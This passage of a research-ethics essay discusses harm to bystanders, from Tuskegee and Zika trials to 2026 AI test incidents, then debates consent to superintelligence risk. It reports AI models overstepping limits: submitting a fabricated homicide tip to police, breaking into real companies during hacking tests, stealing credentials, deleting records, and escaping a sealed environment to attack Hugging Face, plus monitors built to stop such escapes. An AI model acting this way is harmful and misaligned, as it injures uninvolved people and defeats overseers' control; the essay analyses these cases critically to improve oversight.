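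Gert's own theory answers part of the question more firmly by separating moral rules, such as "do not deceive", from ideals, such as helping people. Morality encourages people to follow the ideals but doesn't require it unless they have a special duty. On this view a chatbot may decline to plan the fast but may not exaggerate the risks to scare the user off. Beauchamp and Childress reply that morality does require some help, and that even Gert accepts a duty to help a child who collapses in one's arms. A company that sells its chatbot as a health adviser also takes on the special duties of that role.

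For the remaining conflict, Gert would ask whether people would accept it if everyone knew that chatbots are allowed to refuse such requests. If some would and others wouldn't, the refusal counts as controversial under his theory, which doesn't settle the conflict, so having a theory doesn't guarantee a decision either.

Annoni thinks the deeper problem is that principlism has no account of impartiality, though its authors demand it. A doctor who decides to keep something from a patient is both advocate and judge in the same case. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules for their own models and, in consultation with the US government, decided what to withhold in December. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues add in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) that one team may aim for the greatest total benefit and another put the worst-off first, so both could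 apply the six conditions conscientiously and reach different results. A company can at least publish its reasons under each condition and let outsiders, such as independent cryptographers or doctors who treat eating disorders, challenge them before the decision is final.

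## Bystanders harmed by research they did not join

Bystanders are people or organizations that research puts at risk although they are not its subjects. They can challenge a decision only if they know about it, and they often find out late or never. In medicine, a bystander may be the wife of a man in a drug trial. In several AI tests in 2026, the bystanders were companies whose computers a model had broken into, people whose data those companies held, and a police department.

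### What research rules leave out

The Common Rule requires a review board to judge the risks to subjects before a study starts, but it barely addresses risks to anyone else. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, identifies two exceptions in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Boards must consider the fetus when a pregnant woman joins a study, and institutions need a procedure for reporting unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", though this helps only after something has gone wrong.

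The wives of the men in the Tuskegee study were not subjects themselves. SACHRP recounts that, starting in 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably contracted syphilis from the men.

Research on curing HIV raises the same problem today. Researchers sometimes ask participants to stop taking their medication to see whether the virus stays away. If it returns, a participant can infect a sexual partner. According to *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption*, partners normally don't know about this risk, and researchers don't always offer them preventive drugs or test them for the virus. A participant may hope for a remission, but the partner gains nothing. The same symposium describes a case in which a partner was infected.

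### The Zika trial that did not go ahead

In 2016, while American scientists were responding to local outbreaks of Zika, researchers proposed a human challenge trial, in which they would deliberately infect healthy volunteers to help find a vaccine. Volunteers who consented to infection might pass the virus to people who had not, through sex, pregnancy, mosquitoes or some route that nobody knew about yet.

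An independent panel examined whether the trial could be ethical. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), who served on the panel, report in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* that it found too little value in the trial to justify it at that time. The National Institutes of Health put the trial on hold.

Other challenge trials go ahead with precautions. For diseases that mosquitoes carry, UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* describes keeping volunteers in hotel rooms while they are infectious, having them wear long sleeves and insect repellent, or running the study where the relevant mosquitoes don't live. Strict isolation can reduce the danger to others to almost nothing, as *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* points out, but it is a considerable burden on the volunteers. Some ethicists think researchers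 who can't isolate volunteers should ask the people at risk, or the local community, for consent.

Seema Shah, who chaired the panel, told UW Medicine that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. Some scientists don't notice the risk because nothing prompts them to look for it, and others notice it but do nothing because they don't know what to do.

### Who should protect bystanders

Review boards already read study plans for risks, so they look like the obvious choice. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, disagrees. He thinks that bystanders badly need protection, but that boards are the wrong bodies to give it, for four reasons:

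- Deciding which risks to impose on the public is a matter of policy, and boards have no means of making policy or coordinating their decisions.
- Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger people too, and boards see only studies with human subjects.
- Protecting bystanders may compete with protecting subjects, which is the boards' main job.
- Bystanders usually haven't consented, so they need stricter standards than subjects do, and a board that handled both would probably apply the same standards to both.

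Hausman's own example shows how awkward this division of labor can be. A board at the University of Wisconsin had to consider a plan to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The board limited its review to the patient's risks only after it was assured that others knew about the danger to everyone else. Limiting the review this way would have been a poor way to handle a possible epidemic if nobody else had been responsible for that danger.

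*Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* summarizes the opposing view that researchers have a duty not to harm anyone, and that researchers and boards should therefore address the risks to third parties that they can identify and prevent.

Shah and colleagues propose a separate procedure in which funding agencies would flag studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, and studies with a disputed risk whose value to society depends heavily on circumstances. A small group drawn from a national list of scientists, ethicists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives would then judge each flagged study, recommend precautions and publish its opinion. This answers Hausman's complaint about coordination better than leaving each case to a local board.

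*How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (Eyal, 2019) proposes a "low-hanging fruit" approach while the larger question of what researchers owe nonparticipants remains unsettled. As the name suggests, researchers can start with precautions that protect people and impose little burden, without needing a complete theory of bystanders' rights.

SACHRP gives the job to review boards, but with limits. Boards should concentrate on people who don't know they are at risk or can't protect themselves, and rely on specialist bodies such as biosafety committees where these exist. They should take up a risk to bystanders only if it is greater than minimal, and judge it on four dimensions:

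- Probability is how likely the harm is.
- Magnitude is how severe or extensive it would be.
- Foreseeability is whether anyone could reasonably have predicted it, for instance from earlier studies.
- Causal proximity is how directly the harm follows from the research.

If a volunteer in a vaccine trial infects a relative at home, the relative's illness is a direct result of the trial. But if a doctor then gives the relative a drug approved only for other uses and it causes a rare toxic reaction, SACHRP attributes the reaction to the drug, not the research.

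These limits respond to a real worry about overreach, since researchers already accuse boards of "mission creep", or taking on ever more tasks and doing their main one worse. Hausman asks whether a board that cared about third parties would have to investigate volunteers' private lives, or prefer poor volunteers to rich ones because a poor volunteer's family would lose less income if the volunteer died. He concedes that whoever protects bystanders will face such questions, but says general rules can exclude most of them. One such rule would be to ignore any danger to others that arises only because a study improved a subject's health.

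### Why bystanders may deserve more protection

Bystanders usually can't weigh a study's risks, refuse them, ask for payment or withdraw, as volunteers can. If a healthy volunteer accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a week's fever for a fee, an ethics board may reasonably approve the study. Imposing the same risk on the volunteer's roommate, who has never heard of the study, is much harder to defend.

Asking the roommate first would help, but it isn't always possible. *Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* explains that participants in HIV studies may have several partners, anonymous partners, or a secret partner. Researchers who insist on contacting partners may cause conflict at home and drive participants away. When researchers can't get bystanders' consent, they have to protect them partly by limiting the risk more strictly.

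SACHRP's threshold seems to conflict with stricter limits on risks to people who have not consented, since boards must keep even small risks to subjects low but may ignore small risks to bystanders. The two are compatible if the threshold determines only which risks a board reviews. Every study puts strangers at some risk, if only because volunteers drive to the clinic, and no board could review every such risk. Once a risk is large enough to review, the bystanders' lack of consent is a reason to accept less of it.

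### What a developer owes after an accident

The three principles still apply after an accident. Respect for autonomy requires the developer to notify the people affected promptly, because they can't decide how to protect themselves from something they don't know about. Non-maleficence requires the developer to stop the damage and repair what it can. Beneficence requires it to help prevent further accidents, including at other companies that run similar tests.

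Unlike repair, an apology acknowledges that the developer wronged someone, which can be true even if the person lost nothing. Compensation is less settled. The US government paid the Tuskegee families, but HIV researchers still debate whether they would have to compensate a participant's partner who became infected.

### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 working on the live internet. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form for one of the killings, beginning "I may have information regarding this case". It added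 that it had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the website contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

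The people at risk were the detectives, the victim's family and anyone a believable tip might have put under suspicion. None of them came to much harm, because the site's system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police said this did not make the incident less serious. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

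Anthropic could not have asked the owners of randomly chosen pages for permission, which was a good reason to use saved copies or sites whose owners had agreed to take part. Under the principle of non-maleficence, it should have used software that blocked every submission, since a written list of prohibitions is always incomplete. The test may well have had value, but a model can fill in a form on a saved copy just as it does on the live page, so live access probably added more danger than knowledge.

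Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on October 7, while Anthropic gives the date as October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The 72 days show that nobody was properly watching what the model did. The further nine or ten days are harder to excuse, because by then Anthropic knew. A two-line message asking the police not to act on the tip did not need a technical review. If the tip had reached a detective, that message could have spared somebody a police visit.

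Company representatives then met police officials. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, disclosed this case and others, including some that involved government websites. The company had notified each agency and briefed the White House. Bot Mutiny reports that it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. This is a strong precaution that covers much more than police forms.

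Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes the outcome, but the safeguard that worked in Philadelphia belonged to the police. The deception itself warranted an apology, whether or not anyone believed the tip.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

The false tip was a minor accident compared with those that Anthropic had disclosed earlier. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses such exercises to learn how well a model can hack before releasing it. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three resulting break-ins, and the company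 disclosed a fourth on September 9:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
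- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abort its task.

The companies were not the only bystanders. The people whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded had no connection to Anthropic and no way of noticing.

Security firms break into companies' systems under contracts that specify what they may touch. A company that a model attacks by mistake has signed no such contract, so its protection depends almost entirely on isolating the test. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Beneficence is a good reason to run such tests, because a developer needs to know how well its model can hack in order to choose suitable safeguards. But the tests would have been just as valuable without an open connection, so their value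 can't justify having one.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar accident. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27, though it could reach only two of them at first. Neither had noticed anything, so without the notice they would have had no reason to change their passwords. The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, roughly three to four months before the notice. The fourth incident took even longer to find because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of records.

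Anthropic says that it worked with the two organizations on repairs and later notified all affected parties. A good notice lists exactly what the model took and deleted, because only the company that held the data can warn the people the data describes.

Notice should also be accurate about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on September 9. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The correction matters to bystanders because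 fixing a connection would not make a model less reckless. Anthropic was right to report early and then correct itself, though it admits that its first claims were too strong.

At first, outsiders could do little to check either account. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) objected that nobody could evaluate Anthropic's assurances about its normal safeguards while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 record on September 9 and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to records and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

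### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 differed in that nobody had left a connection open. In the company's account, which Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) summarizes, models in a hacking test found a previously unknown flaw in their sealed environment and escaped through it. They inferred that the test's answers were on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software, and broke into its systems.

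The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days and also passed through several other outside computers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. The owners of the other computers may have been less able to detect it, which makes OpenAI's duty to find and notify them more urgent.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model. It owed it to these bystanders to arrange closer supervision before the test began. A test of whether a model can break into well-defended systems should not rely on the model being unable to escape the test environment. OpenAI could have added live monitoring and an automatic shutdown, and run the test on machines with no physical route to the internet.

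Afterwards, it disclosed the break-in on July 21, called it "unprecedented" and said it was responding accordingly. The disclosure helped people beyond Hugging Face because it prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's later training pause and monitoring rules protect future bystanders. Hugging Face and the other owners were also owed an apology, a full account of what the models had reached, and help with cleanup costs.

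### The incidents on SACHRP's four dimensions

SACHRP wrote its advice for studies with human subjects, but its four dimensions can be applied to these tests as well.

| Dimension | False tip | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High that a model acting on random pages would submit an unwanted form, low that police would act on it | Low in each run, but substantial over many thousands of runs | Unknown beforehand, because the model's abilities were uncertain |
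| Magnitude | Small in the event, larger if detectives had believed it | Serious: stolen credentials, copied user data and deleted records | Serious: intruders in a widely used software library |
| Foreseeability | High, since many web pages contain forms | Fairly high, since a faulty connection is an ordinary mistake | Disputed: the flaw was unknown, but the test was about finding flaws |
| Causal proximity | Direct | Direct | Direct |

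The first three Anthropic incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The probability of an accident in any one run was therefore low, but a board that looked at the whole program should have expected one eventually if the connection stayed open.

SACHRP treats a risk as unforeseeable if it has never occurred and nobody could have predicted it. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in fits this description because nobody knew about the flaw. But OpenAI needed to foresee only that a model built to find unknown flaws might find one in its own enclosure.

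Harm from a test is still direct when the model chooses its own route, because the company starts the model, sets its task and can switch it off. A company could reasonably say it did not directly cause the harm if an employee went home and hacked a stranger, but a model under test does not have that independence. When an infection spreads from a vaccine trial, SACHRP counts the sick relative as a direct victim, even though nobody directs the spread. The harm to the systems that installed the booby-trapped package was also direct. If a criminal later found the stolen credentials and used them to rob a customer, that loss would be less direct, though a careful developer would still try to prevent it.

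The threshold of minimal risk works least well for the false tip. Police departments receive false tips all the time, so a board might count one more as an ordinary risk of daily life and approve the test. But the test sent a model to pages that nobody had chosen in advance. The next page could have held a form for reporting child abuse, and a false report there could bring social workers to a family's door. A reviewer should judge the range of things a test might do, not only what it did.

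The companies were not studying people in these tests, so no review board would have examined them under the Common Rule. This is Hausman's second reason, and AI testing illustrates it better than his own example of nanotechnology. Shah and colleagues' procedure would not have covered the tests either, because it starts with agencies that fund research, and these companies were testing their own products.

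### Harm to groups

Some research harms a group, so nobody could notify each person affected. Hausman distinguishes the risks of carrying out a study, such as infection, from the risks of its findings. As an example of the second, he cites books about Arab culture that influenced how American military personnel interrogated suspected terrorists, who had not been research subjects themselves.

SACHRP gives several examples from medicine and social science. A study of alcohol use in a community can stigmatize residents who took no part in it. A study that used credit scores to predict how well trainee surgeons would perform could encourage hospitals to turn away poorer applicants. Such research often uses data without names, which puts it outside the rules on human subjects, although removing the names does not protect the group.

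AI developers routinely work with anonymous data about people. Suppose researchers train a model on anonymous loan records and find that people from one district of a city repay less often. A resident of that district who has never borrowed money may then find it harder to get a loan, but she can't point to any record about herself that the researchers misused.

SACHRP recommends that boards consider the stigma that comes directly from a study but not the later decisions that other people base on the study. In its example of research on a cluster of teenage suicides, the stigma to families counts, but an insurer's refusal to cover them does not. Under the Common Rule, boards likewise should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. This boundary is sensible for a journal article, since nobody can predict everything that readers will do with it, but it fits a trained model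 badly. If the researchers give their loan model to a bank, the model will refuse people from that district in normal use, which harms them directly.

A group can also lose something its members share, such as the trust between Reddit users that critics of the Zurich experiment worried about. Tip lines could be damaged in a similar way. One false tip wastes a few minutes at most, but if AI agents sent thousands of plausible ones, detectives would have to become more suspicious of every tip, and a real witness might get no reply. No single tip would have caused this, and the witness might never learn the reason.

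Researchers have to give notice and repair harm differently when there is no individual to contact. Before publishing, they can ask members of the group how the findings might hurt them, and SACHRP warns that failing to do so can add distrust to the original harm. They can also leave out a group's name when the result doesn't depend on it. After publishing, they can publicly correct or withdraw a paper. The Liverpool team, for example, retracted its study of social media posts and apologized to the community. The developer of the loan model would have to do more, because a published correction does not change the decisions of a bank still using the old version. It would have to tell the bank, replace the model and ask the bank to reconsider the applications it had refused.

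Consulting a group should not give its leaders a veto over every unwelcome result. A finding that one district has far more lead poisoning than its neighbors may embarrass residents and lower the value of their homes, but it may also finally get the pipes replaced. Ethicists disagree about which body should weigh such harms, but whichever does should hear from tenants with sick children as well as from homeowners.

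## Risks imposed on everyone and the idea of collective consent

Researchers can ask the residents of one district how a finding might hurt them, but they can't do the same when a risk falls on everyone alive. Some people think that advanced AI poses such a risk and that its developers are taking it without permission. Under the Common Rule, this objection falls outside an ethics review board's responsibility.

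### Why review boards ignore long-range effects

Under US regulations, a review board weighing a study's risks against its expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (eCFR). The regulations give only one example of such effects, the effect of research on public policy.

The regulation doesn't include a reason for this limit, but at least two are plausible. A committee of five or ten people can judge whether a dose is safe, but not what society will do with a discovery in twenty years. The limit also protects researchers from political vetoes. Without it, a board member who supports a welfare payment might vote against an economist's study of whether the payment discourages work, for fear that politicians would use the result to abolish the payment.

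Under this limit, however, a board may still count the importance of new knowledge in a study's favor, but may not count the damage people might later do with that knowledge against it. For AI, that damage is often the main worry. If a team pays volunteers to work alongside a new kind of AI agent, the board will check the volunteers' pay and privacy, but not whether the team's training method could make later agents harder to control. If the team tests the agent without volunteers, the board will probably not see the project at all.

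*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to fill this gap at Stanford University. Researchers who wanted money from a large AI grant program had to describe their project's main risks to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science then discussed the risks with the researchers, and the program released the money only after this review. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

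Requiring an ethics review as a condition of a grant is a sensible remedy because it reaches researchers who would never have volunteered for an ethics discussion. However, it affects only those who need the grant, so a company that pays for its own research can ignore it. Even at Stanford, the grant program kept the final decision.

### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

Biologists had a similar argument. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. The experiments had no human subjects, so the rules for human subjects did not apply. The US government intervened as a funder instead, pausing new money for certain experiments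 of this kind from 2014 to 2017.

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that such work should meet the Nuremberg Code's condition that there be no safer way to get the same benefit. They thought there were safer ways, such as studying single viral proteins. Defenders replied that some questions could be answered only with a whole virus, and that good laboratories could contain it.

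*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) reports that the panel that examined the Zika trial proposed a standard for risks to outsiders. Under this standard, researchers must reduce a risk to nearly zero if outsiders can't know about it, protect themselves from it or consent to it.

An AI developer could not currently show that it meets that standard. Biologists can count past laboratory infections and estimate how often containment fails, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people. The worst outcome of AI research may also be impossible to correct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes catastrophes that humanity would probably survive from the permanent loss of human control to AI.

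### The argument that AI is an experiment without consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver asking a family in the back seat whether to jump the gap in a lifting bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks AI companies are in the driver's position but haven't asked the people they are putting at risk.

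The full argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could kill everyone or permanently take control from them.
2. Developers are working towards it without knowing whether it will.
3. Nobody may expose people to such a danger without their informed consent.
4. Most people have not consented.
5. They couldn't consent if asked, because nobody can predict what such a system would do.

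If these are all true, developers wrong everyone by going ahead, even if the result turns out to be wonderful.

Experts disagree about the first premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. The argument requires only that the risk be too large to ignore. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but he puts the actual risk well into double-digit percentages. He adds that developers should have to show that the risk is small, since they create it.

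To support the second premise, he cites the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and recommended more work on the question, but the test went ahead. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and also called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Neither disaster happened, but that does not show that the risks were worth taking, any more than landing safely would show that the taxi driver was right to jump.

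The word "experiment" is a little misleading here, since most of the people at risk are bystanders rather than research subjects, and the argument is about putting them in danger.

The fourth premise is plainly true. Even people who use a chatbot every day have agreed only to that product's terms, not to the development of far more powerful successors.

The fifth premise comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued in interviews that nobody can give informed consent to something no one can explain or predict. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a tester can check that a flight-booking program never picks a departure after the date the traveler needs to arrive, but no one can write a list of such checks for a system that invents new physics. In Nautilus, Hunt and Yampolskiy add that people could foresee a superintelligence's actions only if they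 were about as intelligent as it was.

People don't always need to predict the effects of something to consent to it. The first volunteers to take a new drug can't predict its effects, but they can consent because they know roughly the worst that could happen and are free to stop. People can also understand that superintelligence may kill everyone, and a person could knowingly accept that gamble. But the volunteers know from earlier tests that death is unlikely, while nobody can give reliable odds for superintelligence. People also couldn't withdraw from it afterwards.

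If the premise were true, it would rule out the present race between companies, and no vote, however well informed, could ever authorize superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this conclusion and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, but he would keep narrow AI systems, such as those that help cure particular diseases.

### The veto problem and Hansson's answer

The weakest premise is the third, that nobody may endanger people without their informed consent. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that informed consent is hard to extend from medicine to large engineering projects, because a single refusal would stop the project, and people who can't refuse aren't giving informed consent. The premise would also forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it.

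Steel shows that universal vetoes are also impossible in principle. Suppose a person must either go for a drive, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, or stay at home, which slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbor below. If the pedestrian and the neighbor both have a veto, they can together forbid everything the person could do.

Hansson argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others. This right is overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic can meet this test. A pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars and in return gets ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. The same speed limits apply to everyone, and drivers carry insurance. An outsider who bore the danger without these benefits would have a legitimate complaint, as would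 a pedestrian in a city that let rich people ignore red lights.

AI development meets this test only in part. Many people outside AI companies already benefit from their products, such as families who get better hurricane warnings. But the exchange is far less mutual than in traffic, because a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the staff of an AI company in San Francisco and has no influence on the rules they follow. The benefits she already gets come from existing systems, so they can't by themselves justify the extra danger of building superintelligence. Societies can also learn from car crashes and improve their roads, but they couldn't learn from an AI disaster that left no survivors.

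A fair exchange would also have to count the risks of successive models together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction. He calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter", and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

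### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the point that refusing to build superintelligence would also leave people in danger, since they would go on dying of disease and old age. Hunt and Yampolskiy had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where a healthy person takes a pointless risk. Bostrom compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but without it they will probably die within months, and if it succeeds they may live for many years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure their diseases and reverse aging.

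Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

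If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success adds 20 years and brings the average to 60. The same formula then gives a limit of 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

| Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected years if success means 1,400 | Expected years if success means 60 |
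|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 54 |
| 33% | 938 | 40 |
| 50% | 700 | 30 |
| 97% | 42 | 2 |
| No launch | 40 | 40 |

In a second model, waiting can make the launch safer, just as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. Safety research lowers the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value every year. The formula in Bostrom's appendix then puts the best launch time at about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. Until then, each year of research lowers the risk enough to outweigh the deaths during that year. After that, it lowers the risk by less than two percentage points a year, while about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If the risk starts below 19%, launching immediately is best under this model.

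The arithmetic is correct, and the result depends mostly on the 1,400-year lifespan, which is long enough that almost any chance of achieving it outweighs 40 ordinary years.

### Who is the patient?

A heart patient who accepts a risky operation decides only for themselves. Developing superintelligence would expose all eight billion people to its risks, including those who would refuse, and most of them have no contact with its developers. In practice, a few companies and governments would decide when to start, and they might profit from a success. A surgeon who operated on a whole ward without asking could not justify it by showing that the patients' average life expectancy had gone up, and a similar objection applies to developing superintelligence without collective consent.

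Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. By his formula, if success would add 20 years to every life, a woman with five years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 80%, since 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. A child with 75 years left would gain only if the risk were below 21%. The same launch would affect them both, so at a risk of 50% it would be a good bet for the woman but a bad one for the child.

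Averaging can also hide moral differences between choices that give people the same expected years of life. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Each person's expected years of life are therefore the same whether there is a 50% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that half of humanity, chosen at random, dies so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The second case looks like mass killing, which non-maleficence forbids however much the survivors gain.

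The calculation also leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He accounts for this risk aversion in a later model and finds that it lengthens the best delay but doesn't change the overall picture. But people also value their grandchildren's lives, their language and the survival of humanity, and these don't appear as years added to their own lives. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations.

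In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. His stronger objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. It would be paternalistic to argue that people would want an AI launch if they understood their real interests, and Häggström rejects this kind of paternalism, though not every kind.

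The 97% figure is the level of risk at which, under Bostrom's assumptions, a launch stops increasing life expectancy, not a risk he recommends taking. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online note, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing. Replying to a critic, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall.

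He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should move quickly until a system is nearly ready, then be prepared to pause for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it fully, because they can learn most about its safety when they have the real system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into less careful countries or secret military programs, or become a permanent ban.

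The surgery comparison does show that waiting harms people. A man dying of motor neurone disease did not consent to a ban on research that might have saved him. Failing to cure him is, on most views, less bad than killing him, but he has as much right as anyone to a say. Neither he nor the people who fear the research can have a veto, so the decision has to be made by some collective method.

### Substitutes for individual consent

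One substitute is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to if they could be asked. Emergency doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious crash victim. Steel extends the idea to communities whose government can't legitimately speak for them, where researchers may sometimes proceed without permission if delay would do harm and hardly anyone would object on principle. His example is a study of reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool, since almost nobody wants to suffer from heat. If researchers are unsure whether a fair democratic process would accept their work, that counts strongly against going ahead.

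Superintelligence is a poor candidate for presumed consent. It would affect religion, work, death and who holds power, and informed people disagree about whether to build it at all. A doctor may not presume the consent of a patient who is awake and able to answer, and people can likewise be asked whether they accept the risks of superintelligence.

Elected representatives are a better substitute. Steel argues that no individual can veto another person's driving, but a community can set the rules of the road. In a democracy it does so through its government, so researchers who obey the law already have the community's permission. He accepts that real governments represent some groups poorly, but argues that if every such failure canceled their authority, they would also have no right to regulate fire safety or food.

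That argument works well for a clinical trial in one country, but it is weaker for superintelligence because American voters can't consent for Kenyans or Brazilians. Obeying laws that legislators passed without considering superintelligence is also weak evidence that anyone has authorized it. And governments may want to win the race themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states seeking international influence are likely to commission the most powerful systems, and will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

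*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty between states, which would reach more people but still leave out those whose governments don't represent them. Häggström would start with national elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, but he saw neither condition met in August 2025.

Community engagement, such as public meetings and advisory boards, can improve a project, but it is usually not a way of giving permission. For example, when American researchers want to study emergency treatments without individual consent, they must consult the community and consider its views, but they don't have to follow them. Similarly, an AI company that held public forums before a release might learn about dangers it had missed, but it shouldn't describe the forums as consent unless the public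 could have said no.

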